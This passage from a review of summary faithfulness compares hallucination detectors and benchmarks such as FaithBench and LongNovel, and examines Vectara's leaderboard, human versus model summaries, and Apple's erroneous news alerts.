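Two later benchmarks test detectors on edited summaries. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) introduced SummEdits, which covers ten subject areas and costs less per example than earlier benchmarks. Most language models struggled with SummEdits, although they had seemed about as good as specialized detectors on older data. The best, GPT-4, was 8% below estimated human performance. *SummExecEdit* (2024) also requires the model to explain the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at detection, with 73% accuracy. But no model scored above 0.49 for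 detection and explanation combined, so models seem to flag many faulty summaries for the wrong reason.

*MiniCheck*'s comparison with QAFactEval uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of recent datasets in which people checked the output of language models against documents. The output includes dialogue and answers to questions as well as summaries.

### FaithBench

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) concentrated on summaries that existing detectors disagreed about. They reasoned that experts shouldn't spend time on obvious errors, which a program can find. Ten language models from eight families wrote the 750 summaries of 75 articles. Most of the models were the smallest in their family, because small models are cheap and widely used.

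The articles came from the collection Vectara uses for its public ranking. Some were meant to induce errors, such as a passage that combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on the existing summaries: HHEM-2.1-open, two detectors from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept 115 articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of each article's ten summaries. They then removed articles that contained stray captions or advertisements, or required knowledge of European sports.

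Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, annotated the summaries. Two or three of them read each summary and chose from these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The article supports the whole summary. |
| Benign | The article does not support a passage, but general knowledge, common sense or logic does, so a reader would accept it. |
| Questionable | People could disagree about whether a passage is an error. |
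| Unwanted | A passage contradicts the article, or adds something that is neither supported nor true. |

A summary's overall label is the worst label given to any of its passages. The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Chance-corrected agreement was as low as 0 in the first round. After the discussions, it reached 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but only 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category.

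Counting harmless additions changed the summarizers' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third when only unwanted content counted (48% of its summaries), but came seventh when benign and questionable content counted too (83%). GPT-4o had the lowest share of summaries with unwanted content (40%), and Qwen2.5-7B had the highest (73%). These figures apply only to difficult articles and are much higher than the models' usual error rates.

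Bao and colleagues then tested detectors against the labels. They counted benign summaries as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Used to choose the articles |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check separate claims | 62.3% | No |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% | No |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2% | Yes |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.2% | No |
| TrueTeacher | 52.9% | Yes |
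| HHEM-2.1-open | 52.0% | Yes |
| AlignScore, large version | 52.0% | No |
| True-NLI | 51.0% | Yes |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 50.1% | No |

No detector did much better than guessing. For nine of the 13, more than 70% of the mistakes were serious ones, in which the detector accepted an inconsistent summary as consistent.

Bao and colleagues chose the articles in a way that guarantees low scores for the detectors used in the selection. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%. This effect doesn't apply directly to MiniCheck and AlignScore, which weren't used in the selection but still scored only 50% to 55%. They may have trouble with the same cases because they work similarly to the other detectors. FaithBench therefore shows that detectors are unreliable on disputed summaries,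 but not how often such summaries occur.

### A comparison across four datasets

Tamber and colleagues tested many of the same detectors on FaithBench and three less extreme datasets: AggreFact's newest group of summaries, RAGTruth's summaries, and TofuEval's meeting summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries. The four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, o3-mini-high, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1) received a version of Luo and colleagues' prompt for ChatGPT, with no examples. An asterisk marks detectors that Bao and colleagues had used to choose FaithBench's articles.

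| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5%* | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6%* | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
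| AlignScore, large version | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.8% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 58.2% |

GPT-4o had the highest average, 77.4%, and the larger MiniCheck was about four points behind. Without FaithBench, their averages are 82.4% and 79.4%. Training for the task can make up for smaller size. The larger MiniCheck has slightly fewer parameters than Llama-3.1 8B but scored 15 points higher on average.

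AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck did reasonably well on AggreFact, where the summaries come from fine-tuned systems such as BART. On summaries by large language models, they often performed close to chance. Tang and colleagues found a similar drop between older and newer systems. Vectara's HHEM gained little from training on other parts of RAGTruth.

Small detectors did better when they checked a summary one claim at a time instead of as a whole. AlignScore's average rose from 58.3% to 65.2% and the smaller MiniCheck's from 62.5% to 68.8%, but the larger MiniCheck's fell from 73.5% to 71.2%. The small detectors probably accept too many summaries when they check them whole, and each additional claim gives them another chance to find an error.

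Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset is the same. GPT-4o scored 56.2% on FaithBench when Bao and colleagues tested it and 62.5% when Tamber and colleagues did. Tamber's group left out the benign and questionable summaries, used the label that most annotators supported instead of the worst one, and worded the prompt differently.

Even a detector with a balanced accuracy of 77.4% would produce many false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and a detector correctly classifies 77.4% of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones. It would catch about 39 of the unfaithful summaries but also flag about 215 of the 950 faithful ones, so only about 15% of the summaries it flagged would contain an error. It could narrow down what a person has to check, but the person would still need to confirm its results.

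### Long documents

Most summaries in these collections are of short texts. Three quarters of FaithBench's articles, for example, have fewer than about 380 words. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six methods on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

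Few people have labeled summaries of such long texts, so the study tested consistency instead of accuracy. GPT-4o rewrote human-written summaries in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or simplifying them. In another version, it inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable detector should give the original and the rewritten summary about the same score.

Many detectors can't process a document of this length. Mujahid and colleagues therefore searched the source for the sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gave the detector those sentences with their neighbors. They then averaged the highest match score for each summary sentence, as the basic version of SummaC does. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck could process the full document. The table shows the average scores for the court judgments.

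| Method | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, basic version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
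| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

(BARTScore measures how probable the language model BART finds the summary, given the source.)

MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed after most of the edits, but paraphrasing alone lowered the average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38. With a cutoff of 0.5, the average summary would have been relabeled from faithful to unfaithful even though its meaning hadn't changed. Adding a copied sentence raised the scores of five of the six methods, as one would expect from averaging. Scores were less stable for the court judgments than for the stories or the scientific papers.

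The results for negation are doubtful. Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add negations that kept the meaning, such as changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive". But when they checked the rewritten summaries with an entailment model, it classified 54% to 68% of the sentences as contradicting the original summary. For the other kinds of rewriting, the figure was about 5% or less.

Mujahid and colleagues' own example makes it hard to accept their argument that a sentence can look like a contradiction even if the whole summary keeps its meaning. In the original, certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, while in the negated version they "do not learn from observations". If many of the rewritten summaries are false, MiniCheck and UniEval correctly gave them lower scores. The methods at fault would then be those whose scores barely changed, such as AlignScore, which scored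 the negated story summaries slightly higher than the originals (0.20 against 0.18).

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. A detector that gave every summary 0.5 would pass this test. MiniCheck gave the expert-written story summaries an average of only 0.56, and the basic version of SummaC gave them 0.13. Some of these summaries may contain errors, but more likely the detectors couldn't connect a general statement about the plot with evidence spread over the whole story.

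The scores also depended on how much of the source a detector was given. On the court judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 when it was given only single matching sentences to 0.64 when it was also given two sentences on either side. Adding context can therefore change a score more than rewriting the summary does.

*LongNovel* (August 2026) measures detector accuracy on sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its test set contains 600 summaries of passages from Chinese novels and English-language books, and half of the summaries contain errors. The table shows balanced accuracy.

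| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on LongNovel | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

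MiniCheck came close to GPT-4o on short texts but was useless here. A score can fall below 50% because an answer without a valid verdict counts as wrong. The paper concludes that accuracy tends to fall as the source gets longer, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not get worse. The two longest categories have only 100 summaries each, so their figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 at 100,000 tokens runs from 65% to 82%, so its drop from 81% to 74% could be due to chance.

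Checking summaries segment by segment helped only the stronger judge. The researchers divided each summary into short segments, matched each segment with part of the novel and accepted the summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 improved from 81% to 83%, but the older DeepSeek-V3 fell from 68% to 51%. Because every segment must pass, small mistakes add up. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of faithful segments, a faithful summary with 20 segments will pass only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

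LongNovel's labels come largely from language models. Some summaries contain errors that models made naturally, and two other models scored these summaries before a third made the final judgment. For the rest, models inserted errors into human-written summaries. Two people then checked 204 of the test summaries and agreed closely (0.90), but they could compare each faulty summary with a sound one, which makes errors easier to spot. The labels are also lenient, since a summary that scores 3 out of 5 for consistency counts as free of errors.

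The gains from fine-tuning may partly reflect how the researchers made the data. Training on natural errors alone raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 57% to 58% at 16,000 tokens, while training on both natural and inserted errors raised it to 77%. The researchers take this as evidence that inserted errors are good training material. But the test set contains errors inserted in the same way, so the gain may not carry over to natural errors.

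### Mistakes in the labels

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, so a detector loses points when it is right and the label is wrong. *TRUE* reports a review of 80 cases in which its three best detectors all disagreed with the label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 cases, 10 labels were wrong.

Atasoy and colleagues looked for such mistakes in two datasets of CNN/DailyMail summaries: SummEval, with 1,600 summaries, and QAGS-C, the 235 summaries that Wang and colleagues had used to test QAGS. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every summary. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported passage it found. Where the two models and the old label did not all agree, two adjudicators reviewed all 41 cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

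The most informative cases are those in which both models disagreed with the old label:

| Verdict of both models | QAGS-C cases | Adjudicators agreed with the models | SummEval cases | Adjudicators agreed with the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 10 | 9 | 34 | 34 |
| Faithful | 11 | 6 | 29 | 21 |
| Total | 21 | 15 (71%) | 63 | 55 (87%) |

The adjudicators were the study's first and last authors, so they were not independent. They also saw the models' reasons and quotations before deciding, while the old labels came with no reasons.

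But the adjudicators did not always agree with the models. When GPT-5 Mini alone disagreed with the old label in QAGS-C, they accepted its verdict in only one of 12 cases. In 11 of those 12, the model had found no error. The adjudicators mostly favored whichever judgment reported an error. In the table, they accepted 43 of the models' 44 "unfaithful" verdicts but only 27 of the 40 "faithful" ones. They may have accepted so many reported errors because a quoted error is easy to check. Seeing the quoted errors may also have made them stricter than they would have been with only the article and the summary.

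The procedure for breaking ties also favored the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussing a case, a vote among five labels decided it: the old label, one from each model and one from each adjudicator. The adjudicators' votes canceled out, so two models that agreed would always outvote the old label. Such votes can't have decided many cases, because the adjudicators initially disagreed on only five in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval. Even if votes gave the models all of these cases, and we subtract them from the models' wins, the adjudicators would still have sided with the models in 10 of 21 cases (48%) in QAGS-C and 38 of 63 (60%) in SummEval.

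The 71% and 87% are therefore probably too high, but there is good evidence that many disputed labels are wrong. The check in *TRUE* supports this, and its detectors mostly produce scores, not written arguments that could sway a reviewer. Zhang, Feng and Zhou also found unfaithful sentences in summaries that people had approved. A stronger test would use outside adjudicators, give them a reason for each verdict, and hide which verdict came from a model.

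Correcting the labels raised Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. But Atasoy and colleagues assumed that a label was right whenever both models agreed with it, so if the models and the original annotators all missed an error, the models were still scored as correct. For SummEval, they also estimated the results for the 142 disputed cases that nobody reviewed.

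A rough calculation shows how much wrong labels could matter for the other benchmarks. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a detector with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

The second term covers cases in which the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 10% of labels wrong, as in the random sample from *TRUE*, a perfect detector would score 90%. At the same error rate, GPT-4o's average of 77.4% in Tamber and colleagues' comparison would correspond to a true accuracy of about 84%. The formula assumes that the detector and the annotators make mistakes independently. If they tend to miss the same subtle errors, the true accuracy is lower.

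## Error rates of current models in controlled tests

A controlled test gives every model the same documents and instructions. The best-known one for summaries is Vectara's leaderboard, which uses the company's own detector, HHEM. The leaderboard had ranked more than 130 language models by 2025, according to Tamber and colleagues.

### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara gives a model one article at a time and asks for a summary. Vectara's classifier, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the percentage of such summaries is the tested model's hallucination rate. Because the scoring is automatic, Vectara can test new models soon after their release.

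The current prompt restricts the model to information in the passage and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the passage's tone and not exceed 20% of its length. These instructions follow the strict view of true additions, and the ban on inference goes further than the usual definition of faithfulness. The leaderboard's first prompt also restricted models to the passage, but it had no length limit or instruction about inference.

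A model may decline to summarize a text that is unreadable, irrelevant or incomplete. Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate and publishes the share of articles each model summarized as its answer rate. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a model summarizes 95% of the articles and makes errors in 10% of those summaries. If it would have made errors in half of the summaries it refused to write, its rate for the full set would be 12%. Vectara's list of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

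### From short articles to long ones

The first dataset consisted of 1,000 mostly very short documents from sources such as the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues give a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had no more than about 42 words, roughly two sentences.

Vectara's public code repository, *hallucination-leaderboard*, contains a table of results for this dataset dated August 12, 2025. The error rates cover the 831 documents that every model summarized. Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had the lowest rate, 0.6%, and the second-place model (0.7%) had errors in only one more summary. Because 25 models were below 2%, many with almost the same rate, the test is little help in deciding which is best. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo (1.9%) did slightly better than GPT-4.1 and much better than Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%).

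In late 2025, Awadallah and Mendelevitch announced a harder dataset in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. It has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sports. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex, such as a text from an electronic device's manual that explains which pins control how the device starts up. The simpler texts include a first-person article about panic attacks. Vectara keeps the dataset private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on it but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

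The table compares the August 2025 rates with those from the launch of the new leaderboard. For several models, the launch announcement gives the rate only as above 10%.

| Model | First dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
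| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not in the table | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the table | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest error rate on the new dataset. All the models above 10% in the table can reason at length before they answer, but reasoning does not always increase the error rate. On the first dataset, GPT-5 had a lower rate with more reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%). But DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher rate than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first (14.3% against 3.9%). Vectara does not explain the pattern on the new dataset, which may come from something these models share, such as a tendency to draw conclusions from a long text, which the prompt forbids.

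Error rates were consistently higher for complex articles and tended to rise with article length. Longer articles are probably harder to summarize, but the 20% limit also allows longer summaries of them, which contain more sentences that could be wrong. Detectors are also less accurate on long sources, so some of the increase may be due to detection errors.

### How detector errors distort the rates

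Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells access to HHEM and to a program that corrects hallucinations, and the launch announcement recommends both to customers. One of Vectara's own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in the August 2025 table with a rate of 0.9%. This doesn't make the rates wrong, but it is a reason to examine how the detector's mistakes would affect them.

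A leaderboard reports the share of summaries that the detector flags, which includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it misses:

reported rate = (true rate × share of bad summaries caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of good summaries wrongly flagged)

Suppose a detector catches 70% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If 5% of a model's summaries are bad, the reported rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.25%, and more than half of the flagged summaries are false alarms. If the true rate is 2%, the reported rate is 6.3%, more than three times the true rate. The table also shows the reported rates if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the good summaries.

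| True rate | Reported rate, 5% false alarms | Reported rate, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 8.25% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 14.8% |

The detector makes good models look worse than they are and bad models look better, so the gaps between them shrink. If it catches 70% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, a true difference of three points becomes a reported difference of about two. The order of the models stays the same as long as the detector makes mistakes equally often on all of them. Its error rates may differ between models, because detectors tend to give higher scores to copied text, and Vectara's prompt does not forbid copying. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the good summaries by a model that copies and 5% of those by a model that paraphrases, their reported rates would be 4.5% and 8.25% even if both had a true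 rate of 5%.

If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, even a perfect model would have a reported error rate of 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of 3.3% means that HHEM wrongly flagged at most 3.3% of that model's faithful summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* gives the company's own test results for HHEM-2.3, the commercial version behind the leaderboard. It caught at least 75.8% of the faulty news summaries in RAGTruth. On meeting summaries from TofuEval, it caught 58.6% of the faulty ones for shorter transcripts and 73.2% for longer ones. Its balanced accuracies on these two groups, 77.9% and 86%, imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% and 1% of the faithful summaries, respectively.

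If HHEM performed as it did on the meetings, the true rate would be around 17% to 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, instead of 13.6%, and 1% to 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures are only illustrations, because HHEM may perform differently on legal or medical texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The calculation also treats the human labels in TofuEval as correct.

Some direct evidence suggests that the reported rates for the first dataset were too low. The lowest rate was 0.6%, so false alarms must have been rare, at least for the best models, and missed errors mattered more. It is unclear which detector produced the rates, because Vectara's repository lists the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues name the open version. The open version was the weaker of the two in Vectara's comparison, and it caught at most 37.7% of the faulty RAGTruth summaries in any length group.

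FaithBench allows a rough check, since its 75 articles come from the first dataset. Annotators found unwanted content in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries. Even if GPT-4o made no errors in the other 925 articles, its rate for the whole dataset would be 3%, twice the reported 1.5%. The same calculation for two other models gives these results:

| Model | Reported rate, August 2025 | Faulty summaries in FaithBench | Minimum rate for 1,000 articles |
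|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 30 of 75 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 36 of 75 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 55 of 75 | 5.5% |

The minimums are approximate because the two tests may have used different versions of a model, and FaithBench counted a summary as faulty if even one annotator found unwanted content. Still, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower reported rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though annotators found far more errors in Qwen's summaries of the difficult articles. Claude may have made more errors in its summaries of the remaining articles, which nobody annotated, but a detector that misses subtle errors could also produce this ranking.

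### Human and machine summaries compared in 2026

A model's hallucination rate doesn't show whether a person would have done better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a June 2026 paper, compares human-written summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5. It uses five datasets, most of them very different from ordinary news.

| Dataset | Source | Human summary |
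|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Plot synopses by editors |
| SciNews | Scientific papers | News articles for general readers |
| DiverseSumm | Several news articles about one event | A combined summary |
| VISTA | Videos of scientific talks | Abstracts of the scientists' papers |
| EurLexSum | EU legal documents in 24 languages | Official summaries |

Online workers rated six summaries of each of 1,820 documents. Of the 787 people who took a qualification test, the 167 whose ratings were close enough to those of experts took part. Three workers read each document and its summaries, which appeared in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

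Human summaries ranked higher than model summaries in 66% to 90% of the comparisons, depending on the model. They scored between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. For coherence, summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones. When the five models acted as judges, they ranked the human summaries higher even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons, though no model judged its own work.

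The prompt made little difference to the human lead in faithfulness. In a smaller test with 120 documents, human summaries were more faithful than the models' in 68% of comparisons with the main prompt and 74% with a one-sentence instruction. The figure was 65% when the models first listed the most important claims and their evidence, and 64% when they checked and revised their own drafts, so self-correction helped a little.

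Because the datasets are public, the models may have seen the human summaries in training. To rule out this advantage, 81 people wrote 120 new summaries. They followed the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours for each summary, and could consult reference works but not AI tools. With these new summaries, the average human lead over the models in faithfulness grew from 0.34 to 0.39 points, and it grew on each of the five datasets.

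The human ratings are least convincing for the longest sources. Some of the novels have more than 100,000 Chinese characters, and a paid worker can hardly check six summaries against that much text. The workers agreed well on faithfulness for the novels (0.74, corrected for chance), but they may have been agreeing about which summaries seemed trustworthy. The LLM judges provide some support, since they can process more text. On SciNews, they rated the human summaries higher on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third. But judges also become less reliable as sources get longer, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

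*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also includes a small example that readers can check, in which each of the five models wrote an abstract for the paper itself. The paper had not been published when the models were trained. All five abstracts contained errors, eight in total. Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong measure of agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed the name of a fact-checking method from FaStFact to FactCheck and reversed a finding about which scores rise when models judge their own summaries. All of these errors are fluent and plausible, and a reader would need the paper to notice them. One document is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and the researchers who looked for the errors were also arguing that models still make them.

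### The check against outside knowledge

The paper's main factual check uses FActScore and three similar methods, which split each summary into claims and search the web for evidence about them. A language model then checks whether the source or the web pages support each claim, so true information that a summary adds to the source does not count as an error.

Human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries with all four methods, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second run, the methods had no access to the web and accepted only claims that the source supported. The table shows the average score across the four methods in this second run.

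| Dataset | Human summaries | Range of the five models | Human score minus model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 | +0.063 |

On SciNews, all five models scored higher than the human writers. Journalists who explain a scientific paper to general readers often add background that the paper takes for granted. An article about a new battery might explain how batteries store energy, and a source-only check would reject that explanation even if correct. When the methods could search the web again, the human score on SciNews rose to about the same level as on the other datasets, which suggests that most of the journalists' additions were true.

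The human raters also judged the SciNews articles more faithful than the models' summaries, by 0.37 points in a sample of 24 papers. They apparently accepted the added background, although they had the paper in front of them. So whether people or models are more faithful on this dataset depends on whether added background counts as an error. On the other four datasets, the human summaries were more faithful by either standard.

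The scores in the table are useful for comparison but not as error rates. If 79% of a model's claims had support and each summary had ten independent claims, about 90% of its summaries would contain an unsupported claim. Some of these tasks are difficult, but the methods probably also reject many claims that the source supports. For example, it is unlikely that 15% of the content of the EU's official summaries has no basis in the legal documents. False rejections may also affect human writers more than models, because the human summaries used a wider vocabulary and followed the source's order less closely, which makes supporting passages harder to find.

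All four methods used GPT-5.4 to split and check the claims, including those in its own summaries. In the source-only run, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the five models on every dataset except EurLexSum. This could reflect bias, but the human raters also found that GPT-5.4 came closest to the human summaries. Any such bias would make the human lead over GPT-5.4 look smaller than it is.

The web check passes a claim if either the source or a web page supports it, so a summary could contradict its source and still get credit. This makes the check closer to a test of truth than of faithfulness to the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also acknowledges that web searches may find little about Chinese novels or individual EU laws.

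### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In the 2023 paper *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan had people compare human-written summaries with ones that language models wrote from instructions alone. The readers preferred the models' summaries, and Pu and colleagues concluded that conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, whose title responds to theirs, lists their paper among those that found fewer hallucinations in machine summaries than in human ones.

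The newer paper argues that asking people for a single overall preference favors models, because fluent writing can hide missing or false content. This can't be the whole explanation, since the paper's own win rates of 66% to 90% also come from overall rankings. However, its workers also scored each summary on the four qualities, which may have made them pay more attention to accuracy when ranking.

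The quality of the human summaries probably explains part of the disagreement. Much of the evidence that models match people comes from news datasets such as XSum, whose poor references a model could easily beat. The references in the 2026 comparison include scientists' own abstracts and official summaries of EU laws. But better references don't always put people ahead. The best GPT-3 model's summaries were slightly more faithful than those by the freelance writers Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired, while in 2026 paid workers did better than much newer models.

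Those two experiments differ most in their tasks. A short summary of a single news article, like those the freelancers wrote, gives a good model few chances to make a mistake. The 2026 tasks required people and models to condense whole novels, combine several reports or explain research to general readers. The larger human lead on longer scientific papers fits this explanation, as does the rise in Vectara's rates from short news articles to long and technical ones. The evidence is indirect, because no study has varied the length and type of source while keeping the writers, models and raters the same.

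The definition of an error also matters, though less than the dispute might suggest. In the 2026 comparison, switching to a source-only standard reversed the result on only one of the five datasets, SciNews. The definition could matter more in studies that rely on XSum, whose reference summaries contain many details that are missing from the articles.

The models in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* wrote their summaries between March and May 2026, several months after the launch of Vectara's new leaderboard. Models released since then, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, may make fewer errors. Neither test measures how often errors reach readers of summaries in everyday products, where the system may also have to find the articles before it summarizes them.

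## Errors in the news summaries people receive

Phones, browsers and search engines now summarize news for people who never chose a model or wrote a prompt. Companies can change these products at any time, so the evidence about them consists of individual errors that readers noticed and studies that collected a product's output over a few weeks.

### Apple's news alerts

Apple added notification summaries to the iPhone with iOS 18.1, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. When several notifications from one app piled up, the phone put a short summary of them at the top of the stack. In December 2024, one summary covered three alerts from the BBC News app. 9to5Mac reported that it began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and then covered stories about Syria and South Korea. Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself.

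The BBC complained to Apple. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*, it said that audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. The summaries seemed to come from the publishers' own apps, so readers could easily blame the BBC for Apple's mistake. Readers could tap a summary to see the original alerts, but those who believed the summary had little reason to.

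Other publishers had the same problem. Willison (2024) describes a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, which the feature shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". Another alert said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship final before he had played it, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. Vibe 107.6's *Apple suspends AI-generated news summaries after criticism over misleading notifications* lists Sky News and The Daily Telegraph among the affected publishers.

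The Netanyahu alert contains an intrinsic error, much like the summary that turned a heroic teacher into a gunman. The name and the arrest are both in the headline, but the alert misstates the relation between them. Headlines probably make such mistakes more likely because they leave out words and have no second sentence to correct a misreading. The model may also have been weak, since Willison understood that it had about 3 billion parameters and ran on the phone itself.

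On January 16, 2025, Apple announced that it was suspending its news summaries. According to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*, Apple first switched them off in a test version for developers and planned to extend the change to all users later. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that in this version, iOS 18.3, summaries for other kinds of apps remained but now appeared in italics, with a warning that they might contain mistakes, and users could turn them off from the lock screen. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple promised to bring the news summaries back in a future update.

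These cases show that serious errors reached the public, but not how often. Readers reported the alerts that were obviously wrong, while a summary with a slightly wrong number could easily have gone unnoticed. Estimating an error rate requires a sample that also includes correct summaries.

### Assistants that answer questions about the news

In February 2025, the BBC published a study of AI assistants, *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. That October, it published a larger international study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, with the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) cite both studies as evidence that assistants can introduce factual errors, distort their sources or fail to credit them correctly.

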